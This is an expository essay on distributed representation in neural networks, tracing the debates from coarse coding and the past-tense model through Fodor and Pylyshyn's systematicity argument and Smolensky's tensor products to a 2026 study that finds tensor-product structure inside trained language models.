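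In a coarse code, each unit responds to a dot anywhere within a large circle, and the circles overlap. If the radius is a fifth of the square's side, the dot's path cuts through every circle whose centre lies within that distance of the path. These centres fill a band two-fifths as wide as the square, so there are about 40. The activation pattern changes each time the dot enters or leaves a circle, so the code can distinguish about 80 positions along the path instead of 10. The true number is slightly lower because some circles extend beyond the square. Each active unit gives only a rough location, but the dot must be where the circles of all the active units overlap.

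The advantage grows with the number of dimensions, *k*. For *n* units with zones of radius *r*, precision is proportional to *n* × *r*^(*k*−1), whereas for a local code it is proportional only to the *k*th root of *n*. An edge in three-dimensional space takes six numbers to describe (*k* = 6), so doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as precise.

The same idea works for concepts. Each unit can stand for a set of things, and a pattern of active units represents whatever belongs to all their sets. Hinton, in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, uses the example of a big yellow Volkswagen and asks whether the brain would already have a neuron set aside for it or create one when needed. Creating one when needed would be hard. Hinton and colleagues imagine a million units, each connected at random to 10,000 others. The chance that a given unit connects to six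 particular others is 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion, so the chance that any of the million does is one in a million. A distributed code needs no spare unit because it represents a new concept as a new pattern over existing units.

Hinton and colleagues describe the limits of coarse coding. If several dots lie close together, many of the circular zones contain more than one and the pattern no longer shows where each dot is, so the zones should be about as wide as the usual gap between dots. Neighbouring positions also share most of their units, so the code works well only when neighbours need similar responses. A more serious difficulty is the binding problem. If one group of units codes a dot's horizontal position and another its vertical position, dots at (1, 1) and (2, 2) produce the same activity as dots at (1, 2) and (2, 1). Units that respond to combinations can solve this, but this requires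 more units. Binding also matters to the symbolic school's objection about systematicity, the fact that people who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John".

Even in 1986, not everybody who modelled the brain with networks accepted the coding claim. In *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, Feldman (1986) rejected both a single neuron for each concept and a fully distributed code. He argued that a compact code, derived from the single-neuron idea, fits the facts better.

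Hinton and colleagues tested superposed storage on a network that linked 20 three-letter words to random "meanings", using 30 units for letters, 30 for elements of meaning and 20 in between. Each middle unit was used for many words. After long training, the network was right 99.9% of the time. Removing one middle unit typically caused a few more errors on several words rather than erasing any single word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, 83 of which were exactly the meaning of a different word.

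The most telling result came from retraining a damaged network. Random noise in the weights cut its accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. When the researchers retrained it on only some of the words, it also improved considerably on the others. Similarity between words cannot explain this, since their meanings were random. Every weight helped to store the retrained words, so relearning them removed noise from weights that the other words also used. A network with a separate unit for each word would not recover in this way. The vocabulary was only twenty words, but the network clearly stored them across many connections.

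### Two family trees

So far, a modeller has had to choose the patterns. Giving chimpanzees and gorillas similar patterns already builds in much of the relationship between them. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, asked whether a network could find useful patterns by itself.

He drew up two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. The trees have the same shape, so each English person has an Italian counterpart. Twelve relationships, such as father, wife and aunt, yield 104 facts of the form "Colin has aunts Jennifer and Margaret". Given a person and a relationship, the network has to activate the right answer or answers. Each person has their own unit in the input and output, so nothing in the input shows that two people are alike. However, the 24 person units feed into only six hidden units, so the network has to represent each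 person as a pattern over those six. The 12 relationship units feed into another six. Both groups of six feed into a layer of 12 units, followed by another layer of six and then the output.

Hinton trained the network with backpropagation on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times, and then examined the weights into the six person units. One unit mainly distinguished English people from Italians, and most of the others ignored nationality, so counterparts in the two families had very similar patterns. Another unit coded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one. A third coded which branch of the family a person belonged to. The training data didn't label nationality, generation or branch, but these features help the network predict answers. If the person is old and the relationship is "husband", for instance, the answer must be old too. Hinton calls this a micro-inference.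 A connection that supports such an inference helps to store many facts, because those facts share a structure.

None of the six person units coded sex. Hinton's explanation is that the relationship already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is female whoever's aunt she is. One of the six relationship units coded the sex of the answer. The network learned the distinctions that helped with its task, which need not be the ones a person would list first.

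He ran the procedure twice from different random weights, each time testing the network on the four facts it had not seen. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. The person in each test question had appeared in training with other answers but never with the correct one, so simple association would have favored a wrong answer. That makes the result stronger evidence than it looks, but eight test questions are very few, and the network's answers to them were less clear-cut than its answers in training.

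These results support the storage claim. They also support the coding claim, since each person is represented by a pattern over shared units. They do not support the claim that single units are meaningless, because one unit is well described as coding "generation", which shows that a code can be distributed for people but local for their properties.

### Past tenses without a stored rule

Rules of grammar seem like knowledge that a network would have to store explicitly. Many young children say "came" correctly at first, then start to say "comed" or "camed", and later go back to "came". They can also form the past tense of a made-up verb such as "rick". Nobody has taught them "ricked" or "camed", so linguists had concluded that children learn a rule, "add *-ed*", and at first apply it too widely.

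In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland built a network that makes the same kinds of mistake as children. It has 460 input units for the sound of a verb's basic form and 460 output units for the sound of its past tense. Every input connects to every output, giving 211,600 weights, which all start at zero. Each unit stands for a combination of three features of neighbouring sounds, so many words share it. For example, one unit is active when a vowel stands between two consonants that are stops or nasals, as in "came".

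The researchers first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and it did well on them. They then added 410 more, of which 334 were regular. Performance on the common irregular verbs fell sharply, and for about 20 rounds of training, forms like "gived" were stronger than forms like "gave". The correct forms then recovered, and after 200 rounds the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

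A miniature network in the same chapter shows how this can happen. It has eight inputs and eight outputs, and each "verb" switches on one of units 1 to 3, one of units 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. To form the past tense, the network must keep the first two units and swap 7 with 8, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. A network of this size can store at most eight unrelated pairs, but it can learn all 18 verbs because they follow a pattern. Rumelhart and McClelland then made one verb irregular by leaving 1-4-7 unchanged in the past tense.

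When the network had seen only the exception verb, 1-4-7, and one regular verb, it got each output unit right nearly 90% of the time. After ten rounds with all 18 verbs, it was wrongly turning 1-4-7 into 1-4-8, because training on the 17 regular verbs moved the shared weights in the opposite direction from training on the exception. After 500 rounds it handled all 18. Inputs 1 and 4 by then had strong connections to output 7, and other weights had shifted so that 1-5-7 and 2-4-7 still followed the pattern. No single weight contains the rule or stores only the exception. The weights needed to remember the exception also depend on which other verbs the network knows, which is why its early learning about 1-4-7 stopped working when the others were added.

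Rumelhart and McClelland accept that rules describe how people speak, and they compare this to the way a rule can describe the hexagons in a honeycomb. On their account, the hexagons form because balls of wax press against each other, and the rule is not stated anywhere in the wax.

The full network's most important test was on 86 verbs it had not been trained on, and the results were mixed. It got more than 90% of the sound features right, and its candidates for new irregular verbs included "wept" and "clung". For 48 of the 72 regular verbs, the correct past tense was the only strong candidate. For another 12 it was one of several strong candidates, and for the remaining 12 it was not a strong candidate. Some of the mistakes were strange, such as "membled" for "mailed" and "squawked" for "squatted".

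Pinker and Prince published the main attack on the model, *On Language and Connectionism*, in 1988. They called the model a tour de force because it was explicit enough to test, but argued that it fails. One objection is that it cannot represent certain words. Its input records which triples of sounds occur in a word but not where or how often, so if each letter were a sound, "banana" and a longer "bananana" would have the same representation. They also objected that the model can learn rules found in no human language, so it does not explain why languages have the rules they do. They held that it cannot account for the differences between regular and irregular verbs, and that it does not master the past tense, which the results for new verbs confirm.

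They also rejected its explanation of the stage at which children say "comed". The training schedule is a weak point. The network's errors begin in the eleventh round, when the researchers raised its vocabulary from ten verbs to 420 and made most of them regular. Rumelhart and McClelland admit that this exaggerates how suddenly a child's vocabulary grows, though they note that real growth is also fast. But if the errors depend on that jump, the network explains children's errors only if children experience a similar one.

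Connectionists had several replies. Rumelhart and McClelland had already pointed out that children don't follow rules perfectly either. In a 1958 experiment, young children gave the regular past tense of made-up verbs only 51% of the time. Later modellers replaced the triples with templates that line up the sounds of a word, which answered some objections to the input code while keeping shared weights. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) argue that the past tense is "quasiregular", meaning that verbs follow one main pattern to different degrees. "Kept" changes its vowel but still ends in a *t* sound, as "stepped" does, while "went" has nothing in common with "go". A single network with shared weights can use the partial regularity in "kept". A theory with a rule for regular verbs and a separate list of exceptions has to explain why the exceptions look so much like regular verbs.

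Rule theorists also revised their theories. One hybrid theory keeps a rule for regular verbs but gives irregular verbs to an associative memory much like Rumelhart and McClelland's. Other rule theorists built better symbolic learners, such as the program described in *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs*, which learns decision trees. In direct comparisons, it handled new verbs better than the neural networks of its time.

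The objection that networks cannot master the task now looks the weakest of these. Current language models form English past tenses, including those of invented verbs, about as well as fluent speakers do, which shows that a network can learn the past tense without being given the rule. Their success does not show that children learn it the same way, or settle whether training produced something inside the models that deserves to be called a rule.

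### Whether superposition rules out symbols

Connectionists disagreed about how much of the symbolic approach they were replacing. Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to explain behaviour without treating rules as its causes. But in a chapter with Hinton, they wrote that it would be wrong to see distributed representations as an alternative to semantic networks and other symbolic schemes. They described distributed representations as a way of building such schemes out of units, which also adds useful abilities, such as recalling an item from a partial and slightly wrong description. Pinker and Prince call the position in that chapter "implementational connectionism" and use "eliminative connectionism" for the view that networks will replace symbols.

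Van Gelder took the eliminative side in *Why distributed representation is inherently non-symbolic* (1990). His argument depends on defining distribution as superposition. Superposition can be a matter of degree, since items may share all or only some of their resources. According to LibreTexts, he thought this definition covered nearly all the standard examples of distributed representation, including those from optics, but excluded many other kinds of representation.

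The example of the rose and the steak shows why superposition seems incompatible with symbols. A program can copy, move or delete the word "rose" without affecting the word "steak", and its rules depend on this. The network's weights contain no separate token for a rule to act on, because any weight that is part of the memory of the rose is equally part of the memory of the steak. The network may behave as though it followed rules, but its behaviour does not come from rules acting on tokens.

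LibreTexts objects that some symbolic memories are superposed as well. In a traditional semantic network, a single entry for "has fur" can serve both dogs and cats, and older psychological theories that represent concepts as sets of features share them in the same way. Superposition therefore doesn't separate connectionist representations from classical ones. The objection is correct, but the sharing in a semantic network is only partial. "Cat" still has its own entry and links, and deleting them leaves "dog" intact. The boundary between the two kinds of memory is therefore gradual, but the objection doesn't show that the weights contain a token for the rose.

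Networks that store symbols are a bigger problem for van Gelder. David Touretzky and Hinton built one whose working memory held triples of letters in a coarse code. Each unit responded to 216 triples, formed by taking one letter from each of three random sets of six, so no unit stood for a particular triple. The network still used the triples as symbols and applied rules to them. It therefore stored symbols in a code that was superposed at the level of units, which suggests that van Gelder's "inherently" is too strong.

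The items in a superposed memory can also be easier to separate than they look. Subtracting the rose's share in the table from the combined weights changes all eight weights, but it removes only the rose, and recall of the steak stays perfect. This works because the weights are a simple sum. In a network that learns by correcting errors, like the past-tense model, an item has no fixed share, because what it adds depends on what else the network has learned. Van Gelder's argument is much stronger for such networks. Even so, he was not sure of his definition, and in *Distributed vs. local representation* he allows that the essence of distribution might be some property other than how items correspond to resources.

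### What the weights leave open

None of this explains what makes a pattern mean one thing and not another. Hinton noticed this difficulty in his family-tree network. To avoid "awkward questions" about whether the network really understood what "old" means, he suggested describing a unit simply by the set of people for whom it is active. This works well for explaining how the network gets its answers, but we must already know which person each input unit stands for.

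Downes (2009), in *TNP 5. Distributed Representation*, argues from the Jets and Sharks network that the connections settle this as well. Hinton's two families raise a difficulty for this answer. Suppose somebody swapped the labels on the trained network, giving each English person's units the name of their Italian counterpart and vice versa. Colin's units would now be labelled as Alfonso's, and the units for Colin's aunts as those for Alfonso's aunts. Because the two family trees have the same shape, a network that got all 104 facts right before the swap would still get them all right with the same weights. Which family was English therefore depended on Hinton's labels, even though the connections determine who is whose aunt.

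## The symbolic view: meaning belongs to parts and the rules that combine them

Renaming the people in Hinton's family trees did not change how his network ran. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), make the same point about connectionist networks in general. We label a network's units to show what they stand for, but the labels have no effect on what the network does. In a conventional computer, changing the symbols changes what the machine does next. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this difference ruled out connectionism as a theory of the mind.

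They compare two machines that can infer A from "A and B". One is a network with a node labelled "A and B" and a node labelled "A", joined so that activating the first activates the second. Although the label "A and B" contains "A", the first node does not contain the second. To infer C from "C and D", the network needs two more nodes and another connection. The other machine writes expressions on a tape and follows the rule that whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The written expression "A and B" has "A" as a part. The rule responds only to the form, so it also works for "C and D" and for much longer expressions.

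Fodor and Pylyshyn call the tape machine Classical. In a Classical system, complex representations have simpler ones as parts, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and their arrangement. The system's processes also respond to that arrangement. The claim that the mind works this way is called the language of thought hypothesis because it gives thoughts a sentence-like structure.

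Spreading a representation over many units does not give it parts in this sense. Unit X in the table of animals could be labelled "ape", and a list of such properties may be enough to represent a chimpanzee, but it is not enough to represent a thought about who does what to whom. A network whose only active features are "John", "loves" and "the girl" is in the same state whether it represents John loving the girl or the girl loving John.

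### Three reasons to think that thoughts have parts

Productivity is the ability to understand and produce an unlimited number of sentences. Someone who understands "the dog chased the cat" can also understand "the dog chased the cat that ate the rat", and could go on adding clauses. A finite brain cannot store a separate representation for every sentence, but it can build these representations from a limited stock of parts.

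Rumelhart and McClelland had already questioned whether people have an unlimited ability to understand sentences, since almost nobody can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that such sentences overload memory. People easily understand other sentences with clauses inside clauses, and they do better with hard ones when they have more time or a pencil and paper. But nobody has ever understood infinitely many sentences, so a connectionist need not accept that the ability is unlimited. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore base their argument on a property that does not require this assumption.

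Language has a property called systematicity, which means that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. Nobody who speaks English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". If people learned a language by memorising a huge phrase book, they might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Thought seems to be systematic too, and perhaps not only in humans. An animal that can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle can presumably also learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square. Fodor and Pylyshyn admit that whether animal thought is systematic is an empirical question, but they would bet that it is.

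Compositionality means that a word makes roughly the same contribution to every sentence it appears in. "Bess is a brown cow" implies "Bess is brown" because "brown" means the same in both. Idioms are exceptions. Knowing what "the man kicked over the bucket" means does not help to work out that "the man kicked the bucket" can mean he died. Fodor and Pylyshyn think people exaggerate how often context changes a word's meaning. A good book is good to read and a good fight is fun to watch, but on their account "good" means much the same in both cases, namely that the thing satisfies our interest in things of that sort.

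If thoughts have parts that keep their meanings, systematicity is easy to explain. The thought that John loves the girl and the thought that the girl loves John have the same parts in different positions, so a mind that can form one has what it needs to form the other.

A network can tell the two thoughts apart without having such parts. Hinton had suggested features that combine an identity with a role, such as "John as lover" and "the girl as loved", which make the two thoughts different patterns. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that "John as lover" would then be no more closely related to "John as loved" than to "has a handle". A mind could have one feature without the other, which would leave unexplained why people always have both.

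### The implementation dilemma

This leaves connectionists with a dilemma. If a network has no representations with meaningful parts, connectionists cannot use it to explain why thought is systematic. If it has such representations, and processes that respond to how the parts are arranged, it is a symbol system implemented in a network. Fodor and Pylyshyn do not object to networks of that sort. They compare them to molecular models of rocks, which are useful but do not replace geology. A later paper, *Systematicity redux*, puts the challenge in the same terms.

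The argument has a gap, because having parts does not guarantee systematicity either. A symbol system could have a rule that a sentence is a subject, then "loves", then an object, but list only "John" as a subject and only "the girl" as an object. This system would be fully Classical, yet it could produce "John loves the girl" and not "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn avoid this by assuming that "John" and "the girl" belong to the same grammatical category and can fill either position. That is reasonable for English, but it goes beyond the claim that sentences have parts.

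Several critics made this objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It matters because Fodor and Brian McLaughlin had set a stricter standard in 1990. They conceded that training can make a network systematic, but pointed out that it can also produce a network that recognises "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John". They wanted systematicity to follow as a matter of natural law, not from lucky training. Classical systems do not meet that standard either, so the systematicity argument is better read as an argument about which explanation is simpler. It still has some force, since a system with reusable parts needs only one extra assumption, while a system of unrelated features needs a separate coincidence for each pair of thoughts.

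### Smolensky's tensor products

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky set out to show that a network could have structured representations without becoming a conventional symbol processor. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), he says the work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

Most networks of the time represented order by giving each position its own units. NETtalk, for example, had seven separate pools of input units for seven letters in a row, so an "a" in the second pool shared no units with an "a" in the third. Smolensky wanted both the items and their positions to be distributed patterns over the same units. His method gives each item, or filler, a vector and each position, or role, another vector. It binds a filler to its role by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. This is the same outer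 product that stored the smell of the rose, except that the products are now activations instead of weights. Adding the products for all the filler-role pairs gives the tensor product representation of the whole structure.

An example with two words and two roles shows how this works. Let cat = (1, 0), dog = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). The example omits the verb because it is the same in both sentences below. Each matrix is written as its first row followed by its second.

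| Step | "Cat chases dog" | "Dog chases cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Bind the subject | cat × subject: (1, 0), (0, 0) | dog × subject: (0, 0), (1, 0) |
| Bind the object | dog × object: (0, 0), (0, 1) | cat × object: (0, 1), (0, 0) |
| Add the two | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 0) |
| Plain sum of the two words | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The two sentences have different matrices, but adding the word vectors without binding gives (1, 1) for both. Adding the role vectors as well still gives both sentences the same result, (2, 2). Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, raise this as a problem for the simplest form of the linear representation hypothesis, which treats a network's vectors as sums of vectors for separate concepts.

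Multiplying the matrix by the subject vector, (1, 0), gives the vector for the word that is the subject. For "cat chases dog", the first row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the second gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), which is the cat. For "dog chases cat", the same steps give (0, 1), which is the dog. This procedure is called unbinding, and a network can do it with one layer of connections. It is exact as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Vectors with two numbers allow only two such roles, so adding a role for the verb would require role vectors with at least three numbers.

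A structure can also be a filler in a larger structure. The matrix for "cat chases dog" could fill the object role in "Mary thinks that the cat chases the dog", so the method offers a form of productivity. In a network of fixed size, accuracy falls gradually as the structures grow, roughly as it does for people.

In this example each entry of the matrix still stands for just one pair. The top left entry, for instance, is 1 only if the cat is the subject. With other vectors the pairs share all the units. Let cat and subject both be (1, 1), and dog and object both be (1, −1). "Cat" as subject is then the matrix (1, 1), (1, 1), and "dog" as object is (1, −1), (−1, 1). Their sum is (2, 0), (0, 2), while "dog chases cat" comes out as (2, 0), (0, −2). Multiplying the first of these sums by the subject vector gives (2, 2), and halving that gives (1, 1), the cat. The same steps on the other sum give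 (1, −1), the dog. (The halving is needed because these role vectors are longer.)

Smolensky did not want networks to use such matrices just to run symbolic programs, which might become faster and better able to survive hardware faults but would be "just as brittle". In his view, a network could hold the grammatical structure of a sentence as a tensor product and interpret the sentence by satisfying many soft constraints at once, as connectionist networks usually do. Most of the processing would then not be symbolic, even though the structure was. If that is possible, a network can have meaningful parts without only implementing a Classical system.

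### Whether the parts are really there

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity: Why Smolensky's Solution Doesn't Work* (1990, reprinted 1991), Fodor and McLaughlin deny that Smolensky's tensor products have parts in the sense that matters. Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), quotes their central requirement that one expression is a Classical constituent of another only if the first is tokened, or physically present, whenever the second is. For example, anybody who writes "John loves Mary" has also written "John".

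The matrix (2, 0), (0, 2) fails this requirement. "Cat" as subject contributed a 1 to every entry, but no entry is 1. Two entries are 0 because the cat's and the dog's contributions cancelled out. Fodor and McLaughlin argue that something that is not there cannot cause anything, so the network's processes cannot be responding to the cat. On their view, the matrix may represent a structure with a cat in it without having that structure itself.

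The arithmetic suggests a reply. If all four units connect to one further unit, each with a weight of 0.25, the new unit receives 0.25 × (2 + 0 + 0 + 2) = 1 for "cat chases dog" and 0.25 × (2 + 0 + 0 − 2) = 0 for "dog chases cat". It receives 1 for "cat chases cat" and 0 for "dog chases dog". Its activation therefore depends only on whether the cat is the subject, although there is no separate token of "cat" for it to detect. Fodor and McLaughlin could answer that the four activations caused this, not the cat's contribution to them. But in a computer, voltages are the causes, and Fodor accepted that the symbols they realise are causes too. The remaining difference is that the computer keeps each symbol in its own place, and the argument from systematicity does not show that a part needs its own place.

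David Chalmers also offered experimental evidence in 1990 that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a network can process such representations correctly without first extracting their parts. Aydede notes that Fodor and McLaughlin never really argue that this is impossible. They mostly ask how else a process could respond to structure, and Aydede thought in 1997 that nobody yet knew the answer.

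Aydede's main argument is that the traditional reasons for believing in a language of thought require only representations with parts, and processes that respond to how those parts are arranged. The parts do not have to sit side by side like words on a page, which is a detail of how the system is built. A network with working tensor products would therefore have a language of thought. Fodor and McLaughlin would be wrong to exclude it, and connectionists would be wrong to present it as a radical alternative.

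Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, defends Smolensky's claim that his model explains systematicity without implementing a Classical system. Hadley points out that if Fodor and McLaughlin's analysis is right, it probably rules out every connectionist system of the time, not just Smolensky's. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but that their conclusion survives the connectionists' counterexamples. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, argues that Smolensky's solution "still doesn't work".

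All of them were arguing about networks designed or trained for small tasks. No network had yet learned a whole language, so nobody could look inside one.

### Looking for symbols in trained networks

In 1990, Smolensky thought that learning methods were too weak for a network to learn its own representations of sentences. But he predicted that if one ever did, researchers would still have to explain how those representations worked, and would need something like his analysis to do it. He later co-wrote *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether ordinary networks learn tensor products that nobody built into them.

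Their method is called DISCOVER. It tries to replace the vectors a network computes with vectors calculated from an explicit symbolic description of the input. For an input with fillers *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on in roles *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, the replacement is

*W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + *b*

where ⊗ is the tensor product. The matrix *W* and the vector *b* stretch, rotate and shift the result, so that it can match a network whose own coordinates have no obvious order. The researchers first decide what the fillers and roles are. They then adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* until the replacements are as close as possible to the network's own vectors. Finally, they put the replacements into the network for inputs not used in fitting, and check whether it still gives the right answers.

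The equation requires a word in a given role to add the same thing whatever the other words are. For example, changing "cat" to "horse" must move the vectors for "cat chases dog" and "cat chases mouse" by the same amount in the same direction. Most functions that a neural network could learn do not have this property.

McCoy and colleagues began with networks that reverse a list of up to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the replacements gave the right output at least 99.98% of the time in all ten copies of the network. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well, but counting only from the left worked badly. This makes sense because the network must output the last letter first. Giving every letter the same role, which amounts to a plain sum, also failed.

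They repeated this with four types of network and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends. Average accuracy with roles counted from both ends was above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations and 97.3% in the other. Having more adjustable parameters does not explain these results, because roles based on each letter's neighbours, like the sound triples in Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense model, provide 729 roles instead of 21 and always did worse. The plain sum worked well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant.

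Next they tested seven language models: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. A language model computes a vector for each word or punctuation mark at each of its layers. The researchers suspected that the vector for a full stop summarises the sentence before it, so they trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that vector alone. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the network always reconstructed the sentence perfectly. It also did so when they substituted vectors from the equation with subject, verb and object as roles.

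In more complicated sentences, a word's position in the sequence worked better as its role than its grammatical position did. The full stops apparently recorded structure, but more as word order than as the tree of phrases a linguist would draw. Because a separate network did the reading, the test shows that the information is there, but not that the language model uses it.

To test whether a model does use it, McCoy and colleagues replaced all the vectors for the variable part of the input, at every layer, in GPT-OSS, an openly available model from OpenAI. The model then had to use the replacements to do six tasks: arithmetic, logical syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, putting sentences into the passive, changing past tense to present, and turning statements into questions. The roles that worked best were specific to each task, such as "adjective describing the object".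 Each word's vector also had to include the words before it.

The model did almost as well with these roles as with its own vectors. The largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. GPT-OSS itself got only 76% of the syllogisms right, so on that task the equation reproduced the model's level of performance rather than perfect logic.

### Moving an adjective

An equation could reproduce a network's vectors even if the equation's parts had no effect on what the network does. McCoy and colleagues tested this by editing single parts. To change the last letter of Q M Z to U, they subtracted the equation's vector for "Z in third place" from the network's vector and added the equation's vector for "U in third place". The network should then behave as if its input were Q M U.

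Some edits changed a word's role without changing the word. The researchers asked GPT-OSS to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. They subtracted "polite" as an adjective describing the object and added it as an adjective describing the subject. The model answered as if the sentence had been about polite economists. Moving an adjective this way worked 98% of the time. Moving a whole relative clause, which sometimes also required changing a verb inside it from singular to plural, worked 95.8% of the time. The average success rate across 31 types of edit in the six tasks was 90.3%.

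These results are hard to reconcile with Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that such parts cannot cause anything. Each edit changes every number in a vector by a particular amount, and no group of units holds "polite". Yet removing its contribution in one role and adding it in another changes the output just as moving a written word would. "Polite" is still not a Classical constituent by Fodor and McLaughlin's definition, but that definition was supposed to identify the parts that can affect behaviour, and it excludes some that do.

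In the same experiment, the researchers also tried editing only the vector belonging to the word itself. Replacing one word with another still worked almost as well as before, but moving a word to a new role worked much less well. A word's identity therefore seems to be recorded mainly in its own vector, while its role in the structure is also recorded in the vectors of other words.

### Combinations the equation had not seen

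The edits don't answer one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's objections. GPT-OSS might have unrelated vectors for "polite as subject adjective" and "polite as object adjective", as in Hinton's suggestion about "John as lover". Subtracting one and adding the other would work just as well.

McCoy and colleagues tested for this by leaving some combinations out when they fitted the equation. For example, they left out lists with the letter C in third place, but included lists with C elsewhere and lists with other letters in third place. They then used the equation to predict the vectors of lists with C in third place. If the network's code for "C in third place" were unrelated to its codes for C and for third place, the equation could not predict it. At best, the equation could identify the leftover letters and places and pair them at random. A list with three unseen combinations allows six pairings, so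 the prediction would be right one time in six.

The equation did much better than this for almost all the networks. The exceptions were one type of network on the task of taking letters alternately from the two ends of a list, and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. The learned codes therefore seem to combine reusable parts, which Fodor and Pylyshyn said a systematic mind must have.

However, the researchers withheld these combinations only from the equation, and the networks' training data included them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter standard called strong systematicity, which requires a network to handle a word in a position where it never appeared during training. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that networks have often done badly at this. In a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often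 made mistakes when it was the object.

They suggest that training may arrange the combinations in a network's training data into a neat system of parts without giving the network a way to produce new combinations. This could happen in a simple table of word vectors, where the vectors for "king", "man", "woman" and "queen" may line up neatly, but if "queen" never occurs in training, nothing puts its vector in the right place. If this is right, it weakens the original argument in another way. Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred from systematic behaviour that the mind has parts, but a network may have the parts and still behave unsystematically.

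### A learned and approximate symbol system

McCoy and colleagues reject both eliminative and implementational connectionism. The eliminative view is now harder to maintain because the networks usually cited as evidence against symbols turn out to contain something very like them. The implementational view faces a difficulty because the match is not exact, as the 90.3% average for the edits shows. McCoy and colleagues prefer Smolensky's 1988 proposal that networks approach symbol systems as a limit but never quite become one.

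Their best evidence for this comes from the full stops. The reading network reconstructed 71% of complicated sentences from GPT-OSS's own middle-layer vectors and 96% from the equation's vectors, although it had been trained only on the model's. They conclude that the model has a noisy version of the structure and that the equation supplies a clean one. This is plausible, but the comparison favors the equation, which is given every word and its position directly. The model has to gather them from earlier vectors and may have lost some. The result shows that the reading network relies on the structure, but not that everything the model adds to it is noise.

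Zhang and McCoy fitted similar equations to three language models and captured more than 60% of the variation in the models' full-stop vectors, which may leave over a third unexplained. Some of the unexplained variation may be irrelevant to the task, but some may help a model deal with vague or unusual uses of words, which a fixed list of fillers and roles does not cover.

McCoy and colleagues admit other limits. People have to propose the roles, so DISCOVER can confirm a guess about structure but does not find structure by itself. A role scheme that fits may be richer than the one the network uses. For example, roles counted from both ends would also fit a network that counts only from the left. Several rival ways of binding vectors are special cases of the same equation, so a good fit does not distinguish between them. The method describes the finished vectors but does not explain how the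 network produces them. The tests used short inputs with a fixed format. The researchers chose models small enough to run on one graphics processor, so the results provide little direct evidence about the largest systems.

Even with these limits, the experiment supports Fodor and Pylyshyn more than most connectionists of 1988 would have expected. Networks that handle language do contain representations with reusable parts, and they rely on them. Training produced these representations from examples, without anyone designing them, although most of the examples for language models were written by people, who may be symbol users themselves. Each part is spread over many units. "Polite" is a vector over thousands of units, combined with a role that is spread in the same way. The coding claim and the claim that representations have meaningful components are therefore both true of these networks.

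## The relational view: a concept's meaning depends on its relations to other concepts

The edits to GPT-OSS showed that a model can have a reusable part for "polite", but they did not show what makes that part mean polite. Classical symbols raise the same question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the parts of a complex expression may explain its meaning, but something else has to fix the meanings of the simplest parts. According to the relational view, the simplest parts get their meanings from their relations to one another. On this view, the vector for "polite" means polite because of how it relates to the vectors for "courteous", "rude", "guest" and thousands of others, and any vector with the same relations would have the same meaning.

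### Differences, inferences and neighbours

The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure made an early case for this view in lectures that his students published in 1916. French speakers use "mouton" for both the animal and its meat, while English speakers distinguish "sheep" from "mutton". "Mouton" and "sheep" can refer to the same animal, but Saussure held that they differ in value because "mutton" limits how English speakers use "sheep". He concluded that a language consists only of differences between its terms.

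The corresponding theory in philosophy is conceptual role semantics, which Gilbert Harman and Ned Block developed in the 1970s and 1980s. It identifies a concept's meaning with its role in thought, especially the inferences it takes part in. The theory works best for logical words such as "and". Someone who infers A from "A and B", and "A and B" from A together with B, arguably understands "and" completely. For "sheep", the list of inferences is much longer and has no obvious end.

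Linguists found a kind of role that is easier to measure, which is the set of contexts a word occurs in. Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that words with different meanings have different distributions, meaning they occur in different contexts. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same ones. J. R. Firth expressed the idea in 1957 as "You shall know a word by the company it keeps."

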